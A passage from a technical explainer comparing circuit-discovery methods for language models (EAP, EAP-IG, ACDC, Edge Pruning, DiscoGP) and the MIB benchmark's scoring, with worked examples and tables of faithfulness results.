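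*Have Faith in Faithfulness* repairs this with integrated gradients, an established technique for working out which inputs a network's output depends on. The method, EAP-IG, measures the gradient at several points between the altered prompt and the original, then uses the average:

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/N) Σ ∂m/∂xᵥ, summed over N blended inputs

A blended input mixes the initial vectors of the two prompts, for example 40% original and 60% altered. If e changes linearly with the blend, five steps put it at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The slopes at those values are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4, so the score is (0 − 5) × 0.4 = −2.0. This estimate isn't exact, but the edge no longer looks useless, and more steps would bring the score closer to −2.5. With a single step, the method is the same as EAP.

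EAP-IG can also use KL divergence, because the gradient isn't zero on the blended inputs. With five steps, it takes about five times as much compute as EAP, but still far less than running the model once per edge. In tests on three tasks, faithfulness hardly changed beyond three steps.

The paper compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact single-edge ablation on six tasks in GPT-2 small. It used counterfactual ablation, tested circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges, and measured faithfulness with the normalised score f.

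| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| IOI | EAP and EAP-IG both level off near 0.6; exact ablation quickly passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias in pronouns | Both pass 0.8 but trail exact ablation up to 500 edges |
| Greater-Than | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Country from its capital | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | EAP stays completely unfaithful until 1,000 edges; EAP-IG doesn't |
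| Category of an object | At 2,000 edges, EAP is halfway to full faithfulness; EAP-IG with KL divergence reaches it |

EAP-IG with the task score matches or beats EAP on every task, though neither does well on IOI. Using KL divergence instead of the task score removed the shortfall on IOI. On the agreement task, EAP gives a low score to an essential edge, the one from the model's input to its first MLP block. It also selects heads with no incoming edges, which receive only altered information and contribute nothing. After the researchers removed such heads, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges had no edges left.

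The evidence is mixed on whether EAP-IG outperforms EAP because its estimates are more accurate. Its scores correlate better with the exact ones (above 0.8 on every task), but its total error is not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all the edges agrees less well with the exact ranking than EAP's does. The most useful difference is at the top of the ranking, where EAP-IG agrees better with the exact one on roughly the first 50 edges. Most of the remaining edges hardly affect the task, so errors in ranking them matter little.

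A simpler method, averaging two gradients, one from each prompt, matched EAP-IG on five of the six tasks, so much of EAP-IG's benefit may come from not relying on the slope at the original prompt alone. The simpler method would also give the right answer of −2.5 in the example above, but only because the bend happens to lie halfway along. *When Attribution Patching Lies*, a 2026 preprint, proposes a second-order correction, which in general means accounting for how the slope changes.

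### Separate runs and a single ranking

EAP's circuits are nested. The top 200 edges include the top 100, so the difference in faithfulness between the two circuits is the effect of adding 100 known edges. One scoring run gives a circuit of every size from one edge to the whole model, though measuring each circuit's faithfulness takes a separate run.

To avoid some of the dead ends, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* starts from the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. These circuits are nested too, because the method never removes an edge. With a single ranking, one bad score affects a long stretch of the curve, as happened with the edge into the first MLP block. The curve can recover only once the circuit is large enough to include that edge.

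Every point on an ACDC curve comes from a separate search, and the circuits needn't be nested. In the five-edge graph with A tested first, τ = 0.03 leaves A's path and the direct edge, while τ = 0.10 leaves B's path. The two circuits share no edges, so the drop in faithfulness between them would reflect a change of mechanism as well as size, but the curve would not show this.

ACDC also has no setting for circuit size, so someone who wants 200 edges has to try thresholds until one comes close. Some runs produce circuits that are both larger and less faithful than those from other runs. The 2023 comparison plotted these as separate points and drew its curves through only the best runs. The curves therefore show ACDC's results with well-chosen thresholds, which may be better than the result of a single run at an arbitrary threshold.

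In return, ACDC takes some account of how edges interact. It measures each edge after the earlier deletions, so once B is gone, its measurements show that A is essential. Single-edge scores measure each edge with all the others intact, so even exact scores would select a poor two-edge circuit here. Removing one edge raises the divergence by 0.05 for the direct edge, 0.04 for either edge of A's path, and 0.02 for either edge of B's path. The top two edges are therefore the direct edge and one edge of A's path, which does nothing without the other. That circuit has a divergence of 1.00, compared with 0.07 for ACDC's two-edge circuit when B is tested first. At three edges, the ranking includes the whole of A's path and the two methods agree.

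This is why exact ablation is not an upper limit for the methods that use less compute in the table of six tasks. It removes the error of the linear estimate, but it still scores edges one at a time. ACDC also accounts for interactions only partly, since it considers only one order of deletion and never restores an edge that later becomes important.

Syed and colleagues also combined the methods, using EAP to discard most of the edges and then running ACDC on the rest. On the docstring task, this recovered the hand-found circuit better than EAP alone, and it avoids most of ACDC's tests. These early comparisons are now mainly of historical interest, since later work has compared both methods with trained switches and tested them on shared benchmarks.

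### Choosing a threshold in 2026

ACDC is still in use. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) applied it to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of random words. The prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model should produce the target. To test whether a model uses different circuits for rare and common words, the researchers divided words into four frequency bands and added a control that sampled words in proportion to their frequency.

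No hand-found circuit exists for this task in these models, so they chose τ from size and faithfulness alone. For each model, they ran ACDC at 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.000001, each about 2.5 times smaller than the last. They plotted the share of edges kept against KL divergence on separate validation prompts and discarded every threshold for which another gave a smaller circuit with a lower divergence. They then chose one of the remaining thresholds for each model. They tuned τ only on the control condition and applied the same value to every band, so that differences between bands couldn't come from separate tuning.

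| Model | Edges in the model | Chosen τ | Share kept | Edges kept (approx.) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 0.00158 | 32.9% | 440 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 0.00063 | 12.2% | 1,400 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 0.00025 | 4.3% | 3,500 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 0.00158 | 9.4% | 940 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 0.00063 | 2.6% | 2,100 | 0.50 |

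The shares range from 2.6% to 32.9%, but much of that spread reflects differences in graph size. Pythia-70m keeps the largest share and the fewest edges. Pythia-1b has more parameters than Pythia-410m but fewer layers and heads, so its graph is an eighth the size.

The final divergences are between 150 and 1,150 times the thresholds, which shows how far small rises can accumulate over tens of thousands of deletions. (The formula printed in the paper compares τ with the divergence itself rather than with its rise. Taken literally, that would have kept every final divergence below τ, so the software presumably tests the rise.)

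A frontier narrows the choice of τ but doesn't determine it. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed the size of the circuit by a factor of two to three. A reported size, such as 2,100 edges, therefore depends on the divergence the researchers chose to accept as much as on the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their main conclusion holds at the neighbouring thresholds. A finer search would have taken a lot of compute, since the full set of extractions already took about 736 GPU-hours.

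They also compared every circuit with 100 random ones that had the same number of edges. All 75 circuits in the study outperformed all of their random counterparts. This test is easy to pass, because they drew the random edges from the whole graph without requiring them to connect. A random 2.6% of the edges will rarely contain the paths needed to copy a word. Beating such circuits shows that ACDC found something relevant to the task, but is only weak evidence that the circuit is the right size. The test by Shi and colleagues, which compares a circuit's edges with random paths added to it, is more demanding.

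They also ran EAP-IG at the same sizes. In the four larger models, its circuits chose the target word only 2% to 15% of the time, compared with 88% to 96% for ACDC's. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to reach even half of the full model's accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the ranking, which can select edges that don't connect to each other. But a version of EAP-IG has the best average score on the MIB benchmark, so the result may not carry over to other tasks or to other ways of selecting edges from the scores.

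### Different circuits with the same performance

Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted three circuits per condition, each from newly sampled words. Circuits from the same frequency band had slightly more edges in common than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges that two circuits shared made up 38.5% of their combined edges within a band and 36.6% across bands. This small difference is weak evidence that the model treats rare and common words differently. Both percentages are also low, and only 21% to 27% of the edges in that model's circuits appeared in all three extractions from the same band.

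These circuits nevertheless performed alike. When the researchers tested a circuit on words from another draw of the same band, its accuracy was 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on its own draw. They conclude that ACDC samples from a large family of interchangeable circuits instead of recovering a unique one. That fits the five-edge graph, where changing the order of testing swaps one path for its backup. With real prompts, a slightly different sample of words can have the same effect.

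The evidence about frequency bands is less clear. The paper starts with the core of edges that appear in all five conditions, adds the edges specific to one band, and measures the gain in accuracy. The gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band, which suggests that the edges have little to do with word frequency. But the paper describes the added edges as ones found in a single condition, and it also reports that such edges contribute almost nothing. The gains, from 0.12 in the smallest model to 0.76 in the largest, equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. The experiment therefore probably added every edge outside the core, including many that several bands share, which makes the gains on other bands less surprising.

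Two other results support the conclusion without depending on that experiment. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit, so band-specific edges can add little. The researchers also trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised pair. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the same procedure correctly found that the circuits differed in function as well as in structure. This shows that the procedure can detect a real difference, at least when it is large.

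One exception to interchangeability comes from circuit size. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common ones, but circuits found on more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges of the circuits for more common words. Using a single τ for all conditions rules out separate tuning but doesn't make the circuits equal in size, so comparing their performance partly means comparing two points on the curve of faithfulness against size. The pattern in scores mostly reversed on subject–verb agreement, where circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger.

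The way researchers run a circuit can hide such differences. Many studies keep a selected component's entire output, including connections that the search deleted, so the circuit they test is much larger than the one whose size they plot. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping the entire output, rather than only the selected edges, raised the accuracy of the shared core in Pythia-1.4b by 85 percentage points.

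They recommend running ACDC several times on fresh samples and keeping the edges that most runs select. In their experiments, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points. But voting doesn't solve the problem of duplicates. If half the runs keep A's path and half keep B's, a majority vote could discard both.

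## Learning which edges to keep: Edge Pruning

ACDC never restores an edge once it has deleted it, and EAP scores each edge as though all the others will stay. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, decides about all the edges together. It gives every edge a mask, a number between 0 and 1, and trains the masks by gradient descent while the model's own weights stay fixed. The goal is the circuit C whose output has the lowest average KL divergence from the full model's, subject to a minimum sparsity c:

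minimise KL(model ‖ C), subject to 1 − |C| / |G| ≥ c

An edge is either in a circuit or out of it, and gradient descent can't optimize a binary choice like this, so Edge Pruning uses masks that make the choice continuous.

### Blending and rounding

During training, component i receives a blend of two values along each incoming edge:

input to i = Σ [zⱼᵢ · yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) · ỹⱼ], summed over all earlier components j

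Here yⱼ is component j's output in the current run, ỹⱼ is its stored output on the altered prompt, and zⱼᵢ is the mask. A mask of 1 keeps the edge, and a mask of 0 applies ordinary counterfactual ablation. Because every component now receives its own mixture, the program must store the earlier outputs separately instead of as one running total, which takes more GPU memory.

Suppose an edge carries 5 on the original prompt and 1 on the altered one. With a mask of 0.70, the receiving component gets 0.70 × 5 + 0.30 × 1 = 3.8. But no circuit delivers 3.8 along this edge, because a kept edge delivers 5 and an ablated one delivers 1. If many masks ended up at values like 0.70, a low KL divergence during training would be poor evidence about any actual circuit.

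To push the masks towards 0 and 1, Edge Pruning redraws them at random at every training step from what is known as the hard concrete distribution. For each edge it draws a number u between 0 and 1 and computes

s = σ(⅔ · log(u / (1 − u)) + log α)

z = 1.2s − 0.1, with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only log α, which sets how strongly the draws favour keeping the edge. Stretching the range slightly and then cutting off the ends means that some draws land on exactly 0 or exactly 1. With log α = 0.42, three possible draws for the edge above are:

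| u | s | 1.2s − 0.1 | Mask z | Value delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 3.8 |
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1 | 5.0 |

At this setting about 5% of draws give a mask of exactly 1. If training raises log α to 3, about 71% do.

At the end, every mask becomes 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues average all the masks and keep that share of the edges, starting with the highest masks, instead of fixing the cut-off at 0.5. If five masks end at 0.95, 0.70, 0.30, 0.05 and 0, the average is 0.40, so the top two of the five edges stay. The edge with the mask of 0.70 now delivers 5 instead of 3.8. In their runs the cut-off usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8.

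### Reaching a chosen size

A fixed penalty per edge would make circuits smaller, but nobody could tell in advance how small. Edge Pruning instead adds this term to the KL divergence:

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

Here s is the current sparsity and t is the target. Training adjusts the masks to lower the total loss and adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it. So while the sparsity is below the target, both multipliers keep growing, which increases the pressure to remove edges. This is a Lagrangian method, a standard way to enforce a constraint during optimisation.

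In the GPT-2 experiments, the target sparsity rises steadily from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps. Runs tend to settle a little below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues set its final value as high as 1.1 for very small circuits, even though sparsity cannot exceed 1.

Their first version had masks only for edges and struggled to reach high sparsities. They then added a mask for each component, so that an edge survives only if its own mask and the mask of the component it starts from are both on. Switching off one attention head in GPT-2 small's first layer removes all 409 edges that lead out of it, where the earlier version had to turn down 409 masks separately. (They write that the sparsity term covers only the edge masks, but their GPT-2 settings also list targets of about 0.7 for the components.)

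### Results on GPT-2 small

Earlier studies often tested circuits on the same prompts used to find them. Bhaskar and colleagues kept separate test sets for four tasks: IOI with one sentence template, IOI with 30 templates, Greater-Than, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. The 30-template version had 200 training examples and 36,084 test examples.

On single-template IOI and the pronoun task, Edge Pruning was about as faithful as ACDC and EAP at low sparsities and slightly better at high ones. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that these tasks are simple enough for estimating edges one at a time to work well. Edge Pruning's advantage was much larger on the other two tasks. On multi-template IOI, an Edge Pruning circuit with roughly 390 edges (98.8% sparsity) matched an ACDC circuit with roughly 1,040 (96.8%). On Greater-Than, EAP did better than ACDC in small circuits and still performed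 reasonably well at 99.5% sparsity.

They also varied the number of IOI training examples, with all the circuits at about 96.6% sparsity:

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 400 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | 0.88 | 40,759 s | not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.66 | 43 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.22 | 2,931 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

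Guessing randomly between the two names would give a KL divergence of about 0.69, so ACDC's circuits do worse than that here, and EAP's do far worse.

Edge Pruning's running time hardly changes with dataset size because it always takes 3,000 steps of 32 examples. It uses each example about 480 times when there are 200, and most of them once when there are 100,000. It is therefore the fastest method only on very large datasets. With 200 examples, EAP takes less than a hundredth of the time.

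The comparison favours Edge Pruning in one respect, because Edge Pruning trains on the same KL divergence that the table reports, while EAP can't use KL divergence. But Edge Pruning also found better circuits on all four tasks on measures of task performance, such as the logit difference. For Greater-Than, a circuit could do well on the usual score by always answering 99, so Bhaskar and colleagues also compared the probability of the ten years after the starting year with that of the ten years before it, and Edge Pruning still did best. They didn't test EAP-IG, which appeared at about the same time.

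### A model with 13 billion parameters

Bhaskar and colleagues then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a model over 100 times the size of GPT-2 small, as it evaluated expressions such as "(True or False) and (not True)". They found one circuit for prompts that give an instruction and another for prompts that give three solved examples, to learn whether the model uses the same mechanism for both.

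| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, examples | Same answer as model, instruction | Same answer as model, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

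Each circuit comes within three percentage points of the model's accuracy on its own kind of prompt, using less than 0.04% of the edges. The circuits share 653 edges, or 62.7% of the smaller one, whereas two random circuits of these sizes would share less than one on average. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model uses largely the same mechanism in both settings, with some additional components in each.

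The overlap is far too large to be chance, but the unshared edges are harder to interpret. Each setting was run only once, so there is no way to know how much two circuits for the same kind of prompt would have differed. Repeating the runs would have taken a lot of compute, since each took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs.

A circuit of over 1,000 edges is also hard to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues managed to describe one pair of heads. One attends from "and" or "or" to the token just before it, and the other attends from the next operand back to the operator and uses the first head's output. They suggest that the model predicts the value of a nested expression and checks the prediction later, but they didn't test this.

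### What direct optimisation gains and loses

Training all the masks together accounts for how edges interact. If two heads do the same job and the mask on one falls, the gradient immediately favours keeping the other. A mask that drops early in training can also rise again, restoring its edge. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee the best circuit of a given size, but it avoids ACDC's dependence on a fixed order of deletion.

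As with any size penalty, though, nothing in the objective rewards keeping a duplicate, and the random masks actively work against it. If each of two duplicate paths is on half the time, independently, both are off in a quarter of the draws and the output collapses. Keeping one path on all the time uses the same average number of edges and never fails. (This treats the masks as simply on or off, but blended masks should behave similarly.)

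Bhaskar and colleagues found signs of this when they removed single edges from the full model and from the circuit. Every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, but removing some edges slightly damaged the circuit while having no effect on the model. They suggest that the circuit may lack backup components that the model has.

Bhaskar and colleagues also ran the method with 12 random seeds on three of the tasks. The resulting circuits had nearly the same sparsity and KL divergence but differed in their edges. For most pairs of circuits, the shared edges made up 50% to 70% of the pair's combined edges, so two such circuits of equal size had about 67% to 82% of their edges in common. They infer that some components may be vital while others are redundant.

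The main drawback of Edge Pruning for plotting a whole faithfulness curve is that every size needs its own run, which typically takes about 45 minutes on one GPU for GPT-2 small. Moving the final cut-off gives a slightly larger or smaller circuit without retraining, but the masks were trained for the original size. As with ACDC, the circuits along the curve needn't be nested.

Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a circuit that matches the model's outputs perfectly can misrepresent the computation that produced them. They therefore advise using the full model to check any conclusion drawn from a circuit.

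### Scoring the answer instead of the whole output

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, present DiscoGP, another mask-learning method, and evaluate its circuits by task accuracy. They reject KL divergence because, they argue, a circuit for IOI should pick the right name, and it is unfair to penalise it for changing the probabilities of unrelated words. They also object to averaging raw logit differences, because outliers can dominate the average.

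DiscoGP trains the circuit to give high probability to the full model's answer, and its loss also includes a size penalty and a completeness term. The completeness term pushes the rest of the model, with the circuit removed, towards giving every candidate answer equal probability. Unlike Edge Pruning's objective, this favours including duplicates, because a working duplicate outside the circuit would keep the rest of the model accurate. But like other tests that remove the whole circuit at once, it can still accept a circuit that contains only half of a backup path.

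Unlike Edge Pruning, DiscoGP rounds each mask to 0 or 1 at every training step, so the network it trains is always an actual circuit. It computes gradients as if it hadn't rounded the masks. It can also mask individual weights as well as edges.

Yu and colleagues use zero ablation because they argue that the usual replacement values leak information. On IOI, the vectors that edges carried on the original and altered prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means identical directions. The similarity was 0.597 when an unrelated sentence took the place of the altered prompt. But the original and altered prompts differ in only one name, so most of what the edges carry should be the same. Counterfactual ablation is designed to keep that common part, whereas zero ablation requires the circuit to supply it.

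This affects how to interpret DiscoGP's comparison with ACDC. On IOI, DiscoGP kept 2.97% of the edges and reached 100% accuracy, while ACDC kept 2.45% and reached 51.6%, about chance. ACDC searched with replacement values from other prompts, so it could drop edges that are necessary only under zero ablation. The result shows that ACDC's circuit can't work alone, which is a real limitation, but the circuit wasn't selected to do so. The comparison didn't include Edge Pruning.

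### Later work with learned masks

Several methods have since used mask learning. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trains masks that switch individual neurons and channels on or off. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes masks for nodes instead of edges, and *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies DiscoGP to speech models.

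Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running a fast method first to save time. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, tried this by using EAP to discard the least promising edges and then training masks on the rest. On IOI in GPT-2 small, at about 94% sparsity, this cut the time from 2,921 to 1,579 seconds and left the KL divergence practically unchanged (0.188 versus 0.190). The combined method kept all four S-Inhibition Heads, while EAP alone dropped some of them. Gu and colleagues set EAP's threshold very low to protect such heads and haven't yet tuned it. They tested only this task and model.

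#### Different scores, different circuits

The disagreement about KL divergence matters for reproducibility. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran Edge Pruning with different random seeds, training either on the whole output distribution or only on the answer to the task. For the pair of circuits that overlap least, the last column gives the percentage of their combined edges that both contain.

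| Task | Trained on | Average edges | Accuracy | Lowest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | whole output (KL) | 499 | 96.95% | 34.0% |
| IOI | answer only | 320 | 98.65% | 6.4% |
| Docstring | whole output (KL) | 3,428 | 88.25% | 34.4% |
| Docstring | answer only | 1,749 | 99.75% | 10.9% |

Training on the answer gives smaller and more accurate circuits than training with KL divergence, but they have much less in common with each other. Chen, Jin and colleagues think that KL divergence makes the search keep edges that serve the output in general rather than the task. Matching 50,000 probabilities is stricter than choosing between two names, so fewer circuits can do it. This strictness is an advantage if the aim is to explain how this particular model behaves.

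DiscoGP's circuits vary even more. Over 20 runs on IOI, they averaged 987 edges and 99.95% accuracy, yet only 20 edges appeared in all of them. When the researchers also penalised overlap with an earlier circuit, they found two circuits that each scored 100% and had 96 edges in common out of 2,351, compared with about 46 expected by chance. The researchers conclude that a model contains many different mechanisms for one task, all active in normal operation.

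High accuracy under zero ablation is weak evidence for that, as their smallest circuit shows. Its three edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. It chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. In the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues, 10.7 is a Negative Name Mover, a head that makes the names it attends to less likely to be predicted. With nothing arriving at its query and key inputs, it should attend equally to every token. It would then count against "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. If so, the circuit solves the task by counting names, using a head that normally works against the right answer. This is the kind of misrepresentation that Bhaskar and colleagues warned about.

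#### Reproducing the model's mistakes

A circuit that explains the model should also get the same prompts wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this on IOI with Edge Pruning circuits of 256 to 268 edges. Under mean ablation, the circuits agreed with GPT-2 small on 98.3% of the prompts it got right but only 11.4% of those it got wrong. Under the type of ablation they used to select the circuits, average faithfulness was almost 1, but the circuits still reproduced only 17.6% of the errors. Training on KL divergence doesn't prevent this, even though the loss also rewards matching the model's wrong answers.

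Circuits miss many of the model's errors partly because of their size. Zhang and colleagues chose the smallest circuits that passed a faithfulness threshold, and a circuit from EAP-IG with 6,498 edges reproduced 41.7% of the errors under mean ablation. Errors are also rare, so they have little weight in an average. In one test set, the model made 225 errors in 26,000 prompts. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in a search with ACDC, the share reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on the correct prompts fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Rarity is not the whole explanation, because circuits also miss errors that are common. On a set of science questions where Gemma-2 2B gets 38% wrong, circuits with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones.

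The CodeLlama circuits do better by this standard. If the model and the circuits always answered "True" or "False", the accuracy and agreement figures imply that the instruction circuit repeated about 80% of the model's mistakes on its own prompts, and the examples circuit about 69%. The model was wrong on 18% and 11% of those prompts, respectively, so its mistakes influenced training much more than they do on IOI.

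## Scoring the whole curve: the MIB benchmark

The comparisons of ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning described so far used different tasks, circuit sizes and scores. MIB, the benchmark that Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, standardizes all three. Its circuit track has four tasks: IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about colours whose answers are stated in the prompt, and grade-school science questions split into an easy and a hard set. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Not every model suits every task, so the track uses 11 combinations of model and task.

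MIB compares methods instead of single circuits. The ranking of methods could depend on the circuit size chosen, so Mueller and colleagues run each method at ten sizes and combine the results.

They also point out that people use faithfulness for two different purposes. Someone looking for the parts that help a model do a task wants f, the normalised faithfulness score, to be as high as possible. Someone who wants to explain everything the model does, including the parts that work against the right answer, wants f to be close to 1. MIB has one score for each purpose:

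CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

k is the share of the model's edges that the circuit Cₖ includes, and both integrals run from 0 to 1. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best.

### Two invented curves

The ten sizes run from 0.1% of the edges to the whole model. MIB joins the ten measurements with straight lines and computes the area beneath them (the trapezoidal rule). This is a weighted sum of the ten values of f. Each weight is half the distance between the sizes on either side, so the weight at 50% is (1.00 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.40. The table shows the weights and two invented methods.

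| Share of edges | Weight | f, method A | f, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.004 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.0075 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.075 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **CPR** | | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| **CMD** | | 0.08 | 0.06 |

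Method B has the better result on both scores, although its circuits recover none of the behaviour until they contain more than 2% of the model. Method A recovers 90% of the behaviour with 1% of the edges. Most people want a circuit this small and faithful, but finding one hardly affects Method A's score.

If B's circuit at 50% had f = 1.5 instead of 1.0, its CPR would rise by 0.20 to 1.14 and its CMD would worsen by the same amount, to 0.26. (In the benchmark itself, the two scores come from different circuits. Mueller and colleagues rank edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.)

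### Large circuits dominate the score

About 80% of the total area lies between 20% and 100% of the edges, and less than 1% lies between 0.1% and 1%. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 325 edges and 20% is about 6,500. A method that went from f = 0 to f = 1 at the four smallest sizes would improve each score by only 0.014, and the main results are reported to two decimal places. A quarter of the weight falls on the whole model, where f is 1 for every method.

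These weights assume a linear size axis, as the formulas imply, and the scores of random circuits fit that assumption. If a random circuit has zero faithfulness until it contains the whole model, a linear axis gives a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Mueller and colleagues report exactly those values for IOI in GPT-2 small. A logarithmic axis rescaled to the same length would give 0.05 and 0.95.

A low CMD is therefore weak evidence that small circuits are faithful. A method with f = 0 at every size up to 2% and f = 1 from 5% onwards would have a CMD of 0.034, close to the best scores in the benchmark. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* provides a more realistic case. On IOI, EAP and EAP-IG level off near f = 0.6 in circuits of up to 2,000 edges, about 6% of GPT-2 small. If f stayed at 0.6 up to 5% and was 1 from 10% onwards, CMD would be 0.03, the score both methods get in MIB. The two studies used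 different prompts, so the match may be partly coincidence, but the calculation shows that a CMD of 0.03 doesn't rule out large errors in small circuits.

A logarithmic axis would give circuits of up to 1% about 38% of the weight. Method A would then have a CPR of 0.84 and method B only 0.43. But a logarithmic axis has no zero, so someone would have to choose where it starts, and that choice would affect the scores too. Publishing f at each of the ten sizes alongside the area would avoid the problem.

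Mueller and colleagues say that their approach captures minimality and faithfulness together, though they treat it mainly as a way to compare methods. It captures minimality only loosely. A method that needs fewer edges can score better, but the procedure doesn't check whether any edge in a circuit can be removed.

MIB has no completeness score for these models either. Mueller and colleagues considered measuring how well the model works without the circuit, but were wary because removing only part of a circuit can break performance. They can check completeness only in a model they trained to contain a known circuit.

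### Putting nodes, neurons and edges on one scale

Some methods select whole components or single neurons instead of edges. (A neuron here means any one dimension of a component's output.) To compare them, Mueller and colleagues count every circuit in edges:

|C| = Σ (share of u's neurons that are in the circuit), summed over the circuit's edges u → v

Including a whole component counts as including all its outgoing edges. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, or 1.3% of the model's edges, so it alone exceeds the limit for the four smallest circuits. A head in the last layer has only two. Including one of the 768 dimensions of the first-layer head's output counts as 409 / 768 of an edge, or about half. Mueller and colleagues ran the node methods on neurons because using whole components would have left several of the small circuits empty.

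By this count, the 26 heads of the IOI circuit amount to 3,641 edges, or 11% of the model. This is a reasonable measure of how much of the network is running, because a node that stays in the circuit sends its output everywhere. It is less convincing as a measure of how hard the circuit is to understand, since most people would find 26 labelled heads easier to follow than 3,641 separate edges.

### The original results

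The table gives CMD for four of the 11 combinations. All the methods except random selection and information flow routes use counterfactual ablation. The information flow routes method keeps an edge if the sender's output closely resembles the receiver's input. A dash means Mueller and colleagues couldn't run the method.

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Llama-3.1, easy science |
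|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| UGS (learned masks) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |
| Node attribution patching | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
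| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs, the version described earlier, does best overall. The other version blends activations one layer at a time, so its running time also grows with the number of layers.

EAP-IG's lead over plain EAP is small. On the public test sets, EAP-IG averages about 0.068 over the 11 combinations and EAP about 0.075. That difference comes from IOI in Qwen-2.5, and without it EAP would be slightly ahead. On the private test sets, which are reserved for the leaderboard, the lead is larger, at 0.068 against 0.092. Some of these differences may be noise, since the multiple-choice test sets have only 50 questions each.

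Node circuits score badly because each neuron counts as a fraction of every edge that leaves its component, including edges the task may not need. For Llama-3.1 on the science questions, these circuits score hardly better than random edges.

#### UGS

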